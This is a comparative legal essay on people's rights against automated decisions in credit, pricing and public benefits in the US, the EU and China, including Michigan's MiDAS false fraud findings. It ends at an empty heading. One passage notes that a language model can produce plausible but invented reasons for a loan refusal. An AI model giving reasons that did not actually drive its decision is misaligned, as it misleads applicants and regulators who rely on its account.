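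The CFPB has since amended Regulation B to remove liability for disparate impact, in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB had never before interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as excluding such liability, and it adopted the rule after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, considers it unclear whether courts will agree. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

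The rule does not change adverse action notices, but it affects credit scoring more than decisions by loan officers. Intentional discrimination by a loan officer is still unlawful. But a model that is not given an applicant's race can refuse Black applicants more often because of where they shop, without anyone intending it. Disparate impact was the main way to challenge that kind of system under the Act. A notice cannot replace it, because an applicant who reads "grocery purchases" cannot tell how the same factor affected other people.

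American law also leaves gaps in areas related to credit, such as renting and bank accounts. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of a tenant-screening report must tell her about the report but need not explain the refusal. If the information did not come from a credit bureau or similar agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires no notice. In 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people whose accounts it had wrongly frozen or closed, largely because of an automated fraud detection system. The National Consumer Law Center, which cites the case, wants Congress to extend the right to reasons and the right to dispute to all such decisions. A right to a human decision-maker is not among its main demands, which suggests that American consumer advocates also think largely in terms of reasons and accuracy.

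### Who decides when a bureau scores and a bank refuses?

In Germany the same kind of refusal led to a dispute over who had made the decision. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's best-known credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and requested that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

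American law accepts the argument that the lender, not the credit bureau, makes the decision, and requires lenders to state this in their notices. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse also sided with the credit bureau SCHUFA and rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which doubted that Article 22 of the GDPR could be avoided so easily and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

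In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union examined the article's three conditions. It found that a "decision" can include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. Producing a score is therefore an automated individual decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

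The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, only the bank would have to give OQ meaningful information about the logic involved, which it did not have. SCHUFA had that information but would not have to give it to her. SCHUFA would also avoid Article 22's requirements to qualify for an exception and provide safeguards. After the ruling, these duties fall on the company that knows how the score works.

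The ruling also deals with part of the rubber-stamping problem. If a bank's loan officer follows the score in nearly every case, the score now counts as the automated decision, and her signature does not change SCHUFA's duties. This test is more practical than asking what she was thinking, because a court can compare the scores with the bank's decisions.

Under the Court's ruling, whether SCHUFA is making a regulated decision depends on how its customers use the score, and one bank may follow it closely while another treats it as one item among many. According to a 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders act. A bureau that could show that its customers rely less on scores might therefore fall outside the ruling. It is also unclear what human intervention by the bureau would achieve, since a SCHUFA employee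 can correct an entry or recalculate a score but cannot grant a loan.

Because Article 22 is a prohibition, SCHUFA needed an exception to go on producing such scores. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German provision, paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, could supply it. But that paragraph regulates the *use* of scores, not their creation, and the Court of Justice left the German judges to decide whether it was good enough. If it was not, SCHUFA had no legal basis for an activity on which much of German consumer lending relied. SCHUFA might still argue that a score is necessary for the loan contract, because the contract exception refers to a contract with "a" data controller, not necessarily the one that makes the decision. The Court did not settle this point.

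### What the bureau has to explain

Once a credit score could count as an automated decision, the next dispute was about how much the scoring company had to reveal. An Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

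An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation, but the company disclosed nothing further and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the judgment. A second court then appointed an expert. He wanted the company to hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

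In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court of Justice did not go as far as the expert. It held that a person in CK's position has a "genuine right to an explanation" of the automated decision's result and how it was reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not satisfy this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible to her. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a decision to be able to put their point of view or contest it.

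The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. In the worked example, the applicant was 45 points short. A European bureau could tell her that a typical payment record would have earned her 25 more points and typical use of her credit limit 20 more, so she would have needed both to reach the cut-off. The American notice would list the same two factors, but she could not work this out from it.

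The American notice reaches more people than the European explanation. Lenders must send it whenever they refuse credit, without waiting for a complaint. The European explanation is owed only when the decision was solely automated, and usually only on request. The EU Court of Justice ruled in CK's case, over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years after she had won in Austria.

Companies in the EU can no longer refuse outright to explain a decision by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. American law has not had to resolve the same conflict in lending, because a list of principal reasons reveals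 little about how a model works.

German regulators have fined lenders that refused to explain automated decisions. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. The bank had given him only general information about its scoring. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures. The regulators did not need the SCHUFA ruling in either case because the lender's own system had made the decision.

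### A new law for lenders

The German government tried to give scoring a firmer legal basis. In February 2024 the cabinet approved a bill that would have replaced paragraph 31 with a new section on creating and using scores. The bill would have barred companies from basing scores on sensitive data, names, addresses, social media activity or payments into and out of bank accounts. It would also have let people obtain an explanation, give their point of view and have a person decide. The bill lapsed when the early election of 2025 ended the parliamentary term.

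In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which consumers would be able to calculate themselves. The design resembles the American points table, although the pressure for it came from European courts and public criticism rather than from a duty to send notices.

The EU had meanwhile made rules specifically for lenders in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, the applicant has a right to human intervention. This means she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review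 both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her the loan, it must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has these rights.

The word "involves" matters because, unlike Article 22, the directive lets an applicant ask for a review even if a conscientious loan officer made the decision. Nobody has to establish whether the officer's involvement was meaningful or whether the bank drew strongly on a score. Lawmakers have kept human review but dropped the condition that caused most of the litigation over it.

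Some lawyers see less of a change. A comment published on the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen site finds that a proposed Dutch rule with the same rights corresponds in substance to Article 22 and the right of access in the GDPR, with slightly different wording. This understates the difference if the Dutch rule applies under the same conditions as the directive. According to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II*, the Dutch government published its draft decree for consultation on 22 December 2025, a month after the deadline for adopting national rules.

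The directive does not entitle anyone to a loan, and if the score came from a bureau, the reviewer may have little information about it. A bank employee who sees only a low SCHUFA score can listen to the applicant but cannot judge whether the score is reasonable. The applicant can try to get an explanation from the bureau under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but must then deal with both the bank and the bureau.

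A refused applicant also has to know that she can ask for human intervention. *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that nearly two in five respondents in a study published by the Dutch data protection authority in April 2026 did not know they had a right to human intervention in important automated decisions. The directive's duty to tell refused applicants may help, as the American notice does, if lenders do not bury the information in standard wording.

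### Can a lender use a model it cannot explain?

The Dutch authority published its draft guidelines on the right to an explanation on the same day, 21 April 2026. They cover all kinds of automated decisions, and PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) mentions loan assessments as an example. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes detailed requirements for the content, timing and presentation of explanations. The consultation closed on 26 May, and the authority planned to publish a final version later that year.

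The draft's most demanding passage concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce answers without a readable list of weighted factors. According to Mondaq's summary, a company that lets an opaque language model make decisions by itself may find it practically impossible to comply. The article calls this one of the strictest positions so far and argues that the law does not generally require a perfect technical reconstruction. A company can still explain which data it used, which policies applied, how it tested the model and what opportunities exist for human review.

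That reply is fair under the Court's rulings, which require a short, intelligible explanation and not the algorithm. But most of the items on the list describe the system in general, and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what counted against her. A language model can write plausible reasons for any refusal, with no guarantee that they led to it. Invented reasons would break the law in both the EU and the United States, because the Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied" and Regulation B requires the factors actually considered.

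The Dutch draft thus comes close to the position that the CFPB took in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. An American bank with an unexplainable model has to find another model or a different way to generate accurate reasons, and handing the file to a loan officer helps only if the officer has her own reasons for the decision. A Dutch bank, by contrast, can take its decisions outside Article 22 by giving a person real influence over the outcome, though for consumer loans the directive would still require it to explain what the model contributed.

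## China's right to refuse an automated decision

Travel sites did more than banks to bring about the Chinese rule on automated decisions. In early 2018 Chinese newspapers reported that a man who often booked the same hotel room online for 380 to 400 yuan had learned from the front desk that the low-season price was about 300. When he checked the site, the room cost 300 yuan on a friend's account but still 380 on his own. Charging regular customers more in this way became known as *dashuju shashu*, roughly "fleecing regulars with big data". In a survey that the Beijing Consumers' Association published in 2019, 88 per cent of respondents thought the practice was common and 57 per cent said it had happened to them.

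These figures are better evidence of suspicion than of the practice itself. A customer usually sees only one price, and prices also change with demand, stock and coupons, so it is hard to prove in court that an algorithm singled somebody out. In 2020 a woman surnamed Hu, a "diamond" member of the travel site Ctrip, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room and learned when she checked out that the hotel's own price was 1,377.63 yuan. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing ordered Ctrip to pay her 4,777 yuan, most of it triple damages for the difference. The court found fraud under consumer law because Ctrip had promised members like her lower prices, so she did not have to show how Ctrip had set the price.

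Six weeks later, on 20 August 2021, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which took effect that November. The first draft, of October 2020, required automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair, but did not mention prices. After public complaints, legislators added a ban on unreasonable price differences at the last reading. Public anger explains the pricing rule, but not why the same article lets people refuse decisions made without human involvement, since a manager who set both prices by hand would have wronged the hotel guest just as much.

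### What Article 24 requires

Article 73 of the PIPL defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to automatically analyse and assess a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and to make decisions on that basis. The list in the Chinese text ends with a word meaning "and so on", so other characteristics can count. This definition applies to the whole law, including Article 24. Wang Xixin (2026), in *China*, a chapter on automation in public administration, observes that Article 24 does not itself define the term. Wang is right that no national statute specifically defines automated decisions by public authorities.

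The Chinese definition, like the EU's 1995 directive, covers only programs that assess a person, so it is narrower than the GDPR. A program that refuses loans to everyone under 21 might fall outside the definition because the program hardly assesses anyone's habits or creditworthiness.

Article 24 begins by requiring a company that makes automated decisions to guarantee transparency and a fair and just result. It also bars "unreasonable differential treatment" of people in prices or other trading conditions, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Some differences are therefore allowed. Under competition guidelines that Chinese regulators issued in February 2021, even a dominant platform may justify special offers to new users for a reasonable period. Regular customers may therefore lawfully pay more than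 newcomers for a while, a practice close to the one people had complained about.

China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) concludes that the PIPL rejects some people's argument that platforms should not answer for the results of their algorithms because algorithms are a neutral technology.

A company that uses automated decisions to send people information or advertising must also offer an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or give them a convenient way to refuse. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 already required a similar option for search results. Neither rule requires a person to take part in the decision, because the alternative to a personalised product list is normally another computer-generated list.

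Only the end of Article 24 provides for human participation. If an automated decision has "a major influence on the rights and interests of the individual", that person can require the company to explain it and can refuse to let the company decide solely by automated means. The 2020 draft gave these rights to anyone who believed that an automated decision had affected them in this way. The final law left out the reference to belief, which makes it easier for a company to dispute whether the effect was major. The refusal of a loan ought to qualify, but a more expensive hotel room probably does not, so the right to refuse does little for the customers whose anger led to the pricing rule.

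The right to an explanation may apply more widely than the right to refuse, which covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. That word would be unnecessary if automated decisions under the PIPL never involved people. A loan applicant can therefore argue that the bank owes her an explanation even when a loan officer took part in the decision. But the Chinese verb, *shuoming*, can mean just "give an account," and the law does not specify whether the bank must give an account of her case or only of its system.

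### A refusal with no stated consequence

The Chinese right to refuse an automated decision differs from Article 22 of the GDPR on most of the points that matter to a rejected applicant, though the two are easy to confuse. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Baker McKenzie's guide for companies, *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), lists the Chinese rule in the GDPR's words, as a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision.

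| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Right to refuse in Article 24 of the PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Major influence on rights and interests |
| If nobody objects | The company still needs an exception | The company may go ahead |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | None listed |
| Human intervention | Express right under the contract and consent exceptions | Not mentioned |
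| Contesting the decision | Express right under the same exceptions | Not mentioned |
| Explanation | Through the separate right of access | In the article itself |

A Chinese bank may therefore let software refuse an applicant unless that applicant objects. The bank needs an ordinary legal ground for using applicants' data, such as consent or necessity for a contract. According to Baker McKenzie, the bank must also assess the impact on personal information before it starts and keep the records for at least three years.

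For an applicant who does object, the Chinese right looks stronger than the European one because it has no exceptions. A European bank that properly relies on the contract exception can keep its automated process and offer human intervention afterwards. The wording of Article 24 allows a Chinese applicant to refuse even if she agreed to automated processing earlier, or if the bank says it has no other way to handle applications.

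A ruling on the marketing rule supports this reading. A customer named Zuo sued over the use of data from a hotel booking. According to Hunton's *The First Case in China on Personal Information Protection*, the Guangzhou Internet Court reasoned that if a person can refuse marketing, then marketing cannot be necessary to perform the contract. By the same logic, a bank could not call full automation necessary for a loan, because the applicant can refuse it. The court did not have to decide that question, and a bank would no doubt reply that assessing credit is closer to the purpose of a loan than advertising is to the purpose of a hotel booking.

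The PIPL does not state what must happen after a person refuses an automated decision. The bank could give the file to a loan officer with authority to approve the loan. It could also have a clerk confirm the software's answer, because the law does not specify how much influence the person must have. On a strict reading, a decision with such nominal review would still be solely automated, but the applicant would have to persuade a regulator or a court of that.

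The bank might also simply close the application. Article 16 of the PIPL prevents a company from withholding a service because somebody refuses to let it handle her data, unless the data are necessary for the service. But an applicant who wants a human decision may be willing to let the bank use her data, so the article does not fit her case well. It is also unclear whether refusing an automated decision cancels one that the software has already made or applies only to a new one.

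Chinese scholars had doubts about such a right even before the law passed. In a 2020 article, the legal scholar Tang Linyao called the right to escape automated decisions an "illusory promise". *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang Menglu, 2024) lists the difficulty of protecting people affected by algorithms among the weaknesses of the current rules. It recommends specific requirements for the data used in algorithmic decisions, audits of algorithms, and stronger enforcement by regulators and private parties.

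Courts have so far done little to answer these questions, and no well-known judgment applies the right to refuse. A case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in 2025 involved something close to the right to an explanation. A platform had penalised a user because its detection software flagged a post as unlabelled AI-generated content. The court relied on contract law, finding that the platform had broken its contract with the user because it could not adequately explain the result.

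### How much China borrowed

In *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, Li and Chen (2024) list the PIPL's provisions on automated decisions among those that mirror the GDPR, and point out that most of the concepts the two laws share go back to the EU's 1995 directive. Their strongest evidence of copying concerns a different provision, which applies the PIPL to foreign companies that provide goods or services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. Its wording is very similar to the GDPR's, and Li and Chen found nothing like it in earlier Chinese legislation.

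China had tried other models first. Criminal law punished the sale of personal data, and consumer law, under considerable American influence, relied on notice and consent. Legal scholars, who are prominent in drafting Chinese statutes, also prepared or contributed to several unofficial bills. One of these, from 2017, explicitly recognised a right to informational self-determination, meaning a person's control over data about her. Article 24's rules on pricing and marketing come from the consumer-law tradition and treat people as customers who need protection from sellers, while its right to refuse closely follows European law.

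Li and Chen use this history to question the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory that EU rules spread around the world because companies and governments find it worthwhile to adopt them. They instead compare China to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to gain speed on its way somewhere else. In their view, China used the GDPR to draft a respectable law quickly. They expect the state's own priorities, above all control over its national cyberspace, to decide where the law goes next.

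Li and Chen also argue that the Chinese drafters deliberately made some European provisions vaguer to leave officials more discretion. Article 24 fits this description because it omits the exceptions and safeguards that take up most of Article 22. The case that this was deliberate is weaker, since Li and Chen acknowledge that the public has little access to the legislative process and that they had to piece together scattered evidence. Chinese statutes often state a principle and leave the details to regulators, so a short provision may not be an attempt to give officials more discretion. The drafters also added rules that Article 22 lacks, including the ban on unfair prices, which limits what companies can do. Li and Chen's prediction about enforcement rests on better evidence, because they compare the rights in the text with what regulators and courts have done.

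### Human review for the bank's benefit

China's clearest requirement for human review of loans is older than the PIPL and came from the banking regulator. The interim measures on commercial banks' internet loans, issued in July 2020, cover loans that a bank assesses and approves online with the help of risk models, but not loans for which the main credit judgement is made offline. A bank must set up a manual review mechanism as a "necessary supplement" to automatic approval by its models, define the conditions that trigger a review, and write review procedures.

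The applicant has no part in this review. A bank could have an employee check every application above a certain sum, or every file in which two data sources disagree, and never check ordinary refusals. The rule protects the bank and the financial system from bad loans approved because of a faulty model. This supports the idea that Chinese law involves a person in the decision so that somebody is answerable to a supervisor.

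Wang Menglu's account of the industry helps explain why the regulator was concerned about models but did not want to abandon them. Traditional credit assessment relied heavily on manual review and often could not judge small businesses with few financial records. Models trained on online behaviour can fill that gap, although they may undervalue people who seldom use the internet. The data are also not always reliable. In the first quarter of 2022, regulators fined 21 Chinese banking institutions a total of 87.6 million yuan for problems with data governance and reporting, such as giving regulators inaccurate or incomplete data.

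The loan rules may still help an applicant indirectly. They already require the bank to have staff and procedures for manual review, so the bank can hardly tell an applicant who invokes Article 24 that nobody is available to look at her file.

The 2020 version of the Personal Information Security Specification, a recommended national standard, goes further than Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. If an automated system significantly affects people, for instance by setting their credit limits or screening them for job interviews, the organisation should give them a way to complain and support human review of the result. This resembles the European safeguard that Article 24 omits, but the standard does not bind companies as a statute would.

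### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and three other government departments issued provisions on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The provisions cover algorithms that personalise content, rank products, filter search results, dispatch workers or generate text and images. They repeat the ban on unreasonable price differences and prohibit companies from using information such as consumers' preferences and trading habits to create them.

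The provisions require platforms to tell users that they use recommendation algorithms, explain in general terms how these work, and let users turn personalised recommendations off. Users can also select or delete the tags that describe them, such as "new parent" or "likes luxury hotels". If an algorithm has a major influence on users' interests, the platform must explain this and take responsibility for it. Platforms must also run a complaints channel with a stated time limit for replies. The provisions do not repeat the right to refuse a solely automated decision.

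China's rules on recommendation algorithms provide for human intervention for a different purpose, to ensure that the public sees approved content. Platforms must set up ways for staff to intervene in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches, and must actively show information there that reflects "mainstream" values. Staff must be able to overrule the algorithm whether or not a user has complained.

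### Which decisions an AI agent may take

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state's economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued opinions on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking a trip or paying a bill. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gives privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as reasons for issuing the opinions. The official also cites the government's target of having more than 70 per cent of users adopt agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, so the opinions are meant to promote agents as well as restrain them.

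The policy translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may take, those that the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may take alone. Users should keep the right to know and the final say even over decisions the agent takes alone, and the agent should not go beyond what the user has authorised.

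The passage does not assign particular decisions to any of these groups. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place an order, make a payment, delete a file or approve a loan, and the opinions leave these questions to later rules. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the opinions "mandate human oversight", which makes them sound more binding than they are, because the passage on decision-making sets a policy goal and carries no penalty.

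The opinions also protect the user, who may not be the person the decision affects. If a woman asks an agent to find her a loan, she is the user and should be able to stop it from signing a contract. But if a bank uses an agent to assess her application, the bank is the user and makes the final decision, so she would still have to rely on Article 24. City News Service lists financial risk control among the uses the government wants to encourage, so cases like hers are likely to become common.

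For sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant industry regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and may require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely mainly on companies' self-assessments and on the platforms. In both cases, safety depends mainly on supervising the system and much less on reviewing individual decisions.

### Registers, campaigns and a few lawsuits

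China already requires registration of some recommendation algorithms. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public must file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, together with a self-assessment and a description of the algorithm's type and use. The CAC published the first list of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022, with short summaries. Because the threshold is based on influence over the public, the register includes large shopping and video apps but would normally leave out a bank's credit model.

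The CAC is also an office of the Chinese Communist Party, as Li and Chen point out, while European data protection authorities must be independent of government. The CAC shares its work with several other bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which inspects mobile apps, and the market regulator, which can act on consumer and competition grounds. Li and Chen find that officials mostly pursue visible misconduct, such as excessive data collection or illegal sales, and have given little guidance on how people should exercise their rights. In their account, which runs to 2024, the only major fine was about $1.2 billion, against Didi, and it was not based on the PIPL alone.

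Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns. From November 2024 to February 2025, the CAC and other departments ran a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms, including price discrimination. Another began in late April 2026 and lasted four months. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, it dealt first with unregistered models, weak safety checks and unlabelled AI content, and then with fake or low-quality material. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's tougher enforcement mainly to content labelling and new rules for particular sectors. A campaign can make a platform change its prices for millions of customers, which no individual lawsuit would do. But campaigns depend on officials' priorities, and helping people who were refused loans does not seem to have been one of them.

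Individual suits are few and usually concern the collection or use of data. Zuo's is among the better known. According to China Briefing's *China's PIPL in Action*, the court ordered a written apology, deletion of the data and 20,000 yuan (about $2,800) in compensation. The appeal court largely agreed, but dropped the deletion order because the defendants had already complied with it.

Mondaq's *China Releases Its First Guiding Cases on Data Rights Protection* describes a case about an online education app that forced users to state details such as their occupation before they could log in. The court held that this infringed their rights, partly because the app gave them no way to decline. The Supreme People's Court has made the ruling a guiding case, which lower courts should consult in similar disputes. The ruling may help someone who wants to refuse an automated decision because, under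 it, consent is involuntary when the only alternative is to go without the service.

Li and Chen add that courts tend to be tolerant of companies when weighing personal information against business freedom and economic growth, and that people rarely sue public bodies. The PIPL does give claimants some help. A company that infringes somebody's rights and causes damage must compensate her unless it proves it was not at fault. Prosecutors and designated consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of large numbers of people. Such lawsuits would suit complaints about prices particularly well, because an organisation can compare what many customers paid for the same room.

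## Automated benefit checks and traffic fines

Unlike a bank that refuses a loan, a government agency can take money a person already has, and she cannot switch to another agency. Michigan, the Dutch tax authority and the Chinese traffic police have all used computers to find people who supposedly owed the state money. Staff took part at some stage in each place, but in Michigan and the Netherlands they often repeated or worsened the computer's mistakes.

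### How MiDAS found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). MiDAS compared what people claiming unemployment benefits had reported with what their employers had paid them. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS found that she had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she added that she had not meant to give false information.

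The court called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", branching sets of rules that the agency had written, and could not judge anyone's intentions.

Some of the mismatches arose because the agency often spread a person's wages evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits for the other seven. The agency's method assigns her $500 for every week, so she appears to have hidden $3,500. *Algorithm Power and Legal Boundaries* (2025), a law article on government use of AI, describes a similar flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared yearly tax data with the income people had declared for shorter periods.

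The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. In 2015 it billed Patti Jo Cahoo $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She had agreed to receive letters through her online account, but stopped reading them once she no longer claimed benefits. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires went to an address she had left. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had their tax refunds intercepted. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

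### Did Michigan's staff do better than the software?

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of those had been wrongly flagged. According to Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people, some of whom faced criminal charges. The state auditor similarly found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor's figure is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

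The agency's next review included cases in which staff had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was re-examining roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 of these. It had also identified the other 28,000 or so, but staff had played some part in them. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 (47.5 per cent).

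A reversal rate of 47.5 per cent is much better than 93 per cent, but still very poor for findings of deliberate fraud. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases from those the software finished alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to them.

The reasons for the reversals suggest why staff missed so much. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had spread wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed as proof that someone had worked in a particular week. An employee who opened such a file saw the same false income that the software had used. In another 15 per cent, the reviewers reached the claimant and learned new information that a telephone call might have revealed at the start.

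Staff who decided cases themselves also had to apply the agency's logic trees, which required them to find fraud if the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. These decisions had a human in the loop but were still solely automated in substance.

The agency's records sometimes contradicted its account of who had made a decision. MiDAS put the word "batch" beside any stage that the software had completed. One agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the deciding stages were marked "batch" and had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

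CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended a different design in which the software would only suggest a decision for an examiner to review. But the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software and not to agree with it, which would have made agreeing easier for a busy employee. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants, although that reluctance was one of the few protections claimants had.

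In August 2015 the agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings because staff had warned her that the system was making too many of them. According to a second ruling in the same case, by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in 2021, a Department of Labor official wrote to her that September that an automated system could not make these findings, and that the agency had to investigate fully and let claimants rebut the allegations first. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. American law therefore sometimes requires human participation, even though it gives borrowers who are refused a loan no right to it.

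### What due process gave the accused

Due process entitles people to notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes their property, but it does not require a human decision-maker as such. The defendants in the *Cahoo* case argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury because MiDAS might not have decided their cases entirely by itself. The District Court rejected this argument in 2020 because staff had applied the same logic trees as MiDAS and the plaintiffs had shown that the agency did not give them adequate notice.

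The notices were confusing. Claimants received two documents with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency believed the claimant had acted deliberately. The notices also did not mention that people with a good reason could appeal late, although many learned of the accusation only after the deadline. A state audit in April 2016 also criticised the agency for failing to tell people properly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

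Even so, the federal lawsuit against the officials failed. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, let it proceed on the claimants' allegation that the agency had cut off benefits without a prior hearing. In a later ruling, which FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* reproduces, the court decided for the two remaining supervisors. By then the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a larger group, and only four were left. The evidence showed that each had received notices and could have appealed months or years before the state took any money.

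The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough. American officials are personally liable only if they break clearly established law, and no earlier case had ruled against procedures like these. The reasoning is sound on the narrow question of personal liability, but it means a new kind of automated process may harm many people before anyone is personally liable for it.

Claimants did better when they sued the state. One federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement under which Michigan suspended collections from the automated system and reviewed the system's findings. In a separate case, the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund in June 2015, even though he had protested in time. Three months later it admitted that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. He sought compensation beyond the refund.

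In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people in his position could seek damages directly under the state constitution because they had no other adequate remedy. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right without enforcement would be "a mere hope" (Michigan Public, 2022). All three dissenters objected to the majority's new test, and two argued that only the legislature could create such a claim for damages.

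Michigan then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The settlement covered only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015 (Dwyer, 2022), because an earlier ruling had given claimants six months to sue after the state first took their property. Others received refunds, but many spent them on legal fees from fighting the accusation (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

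### The American federal rule

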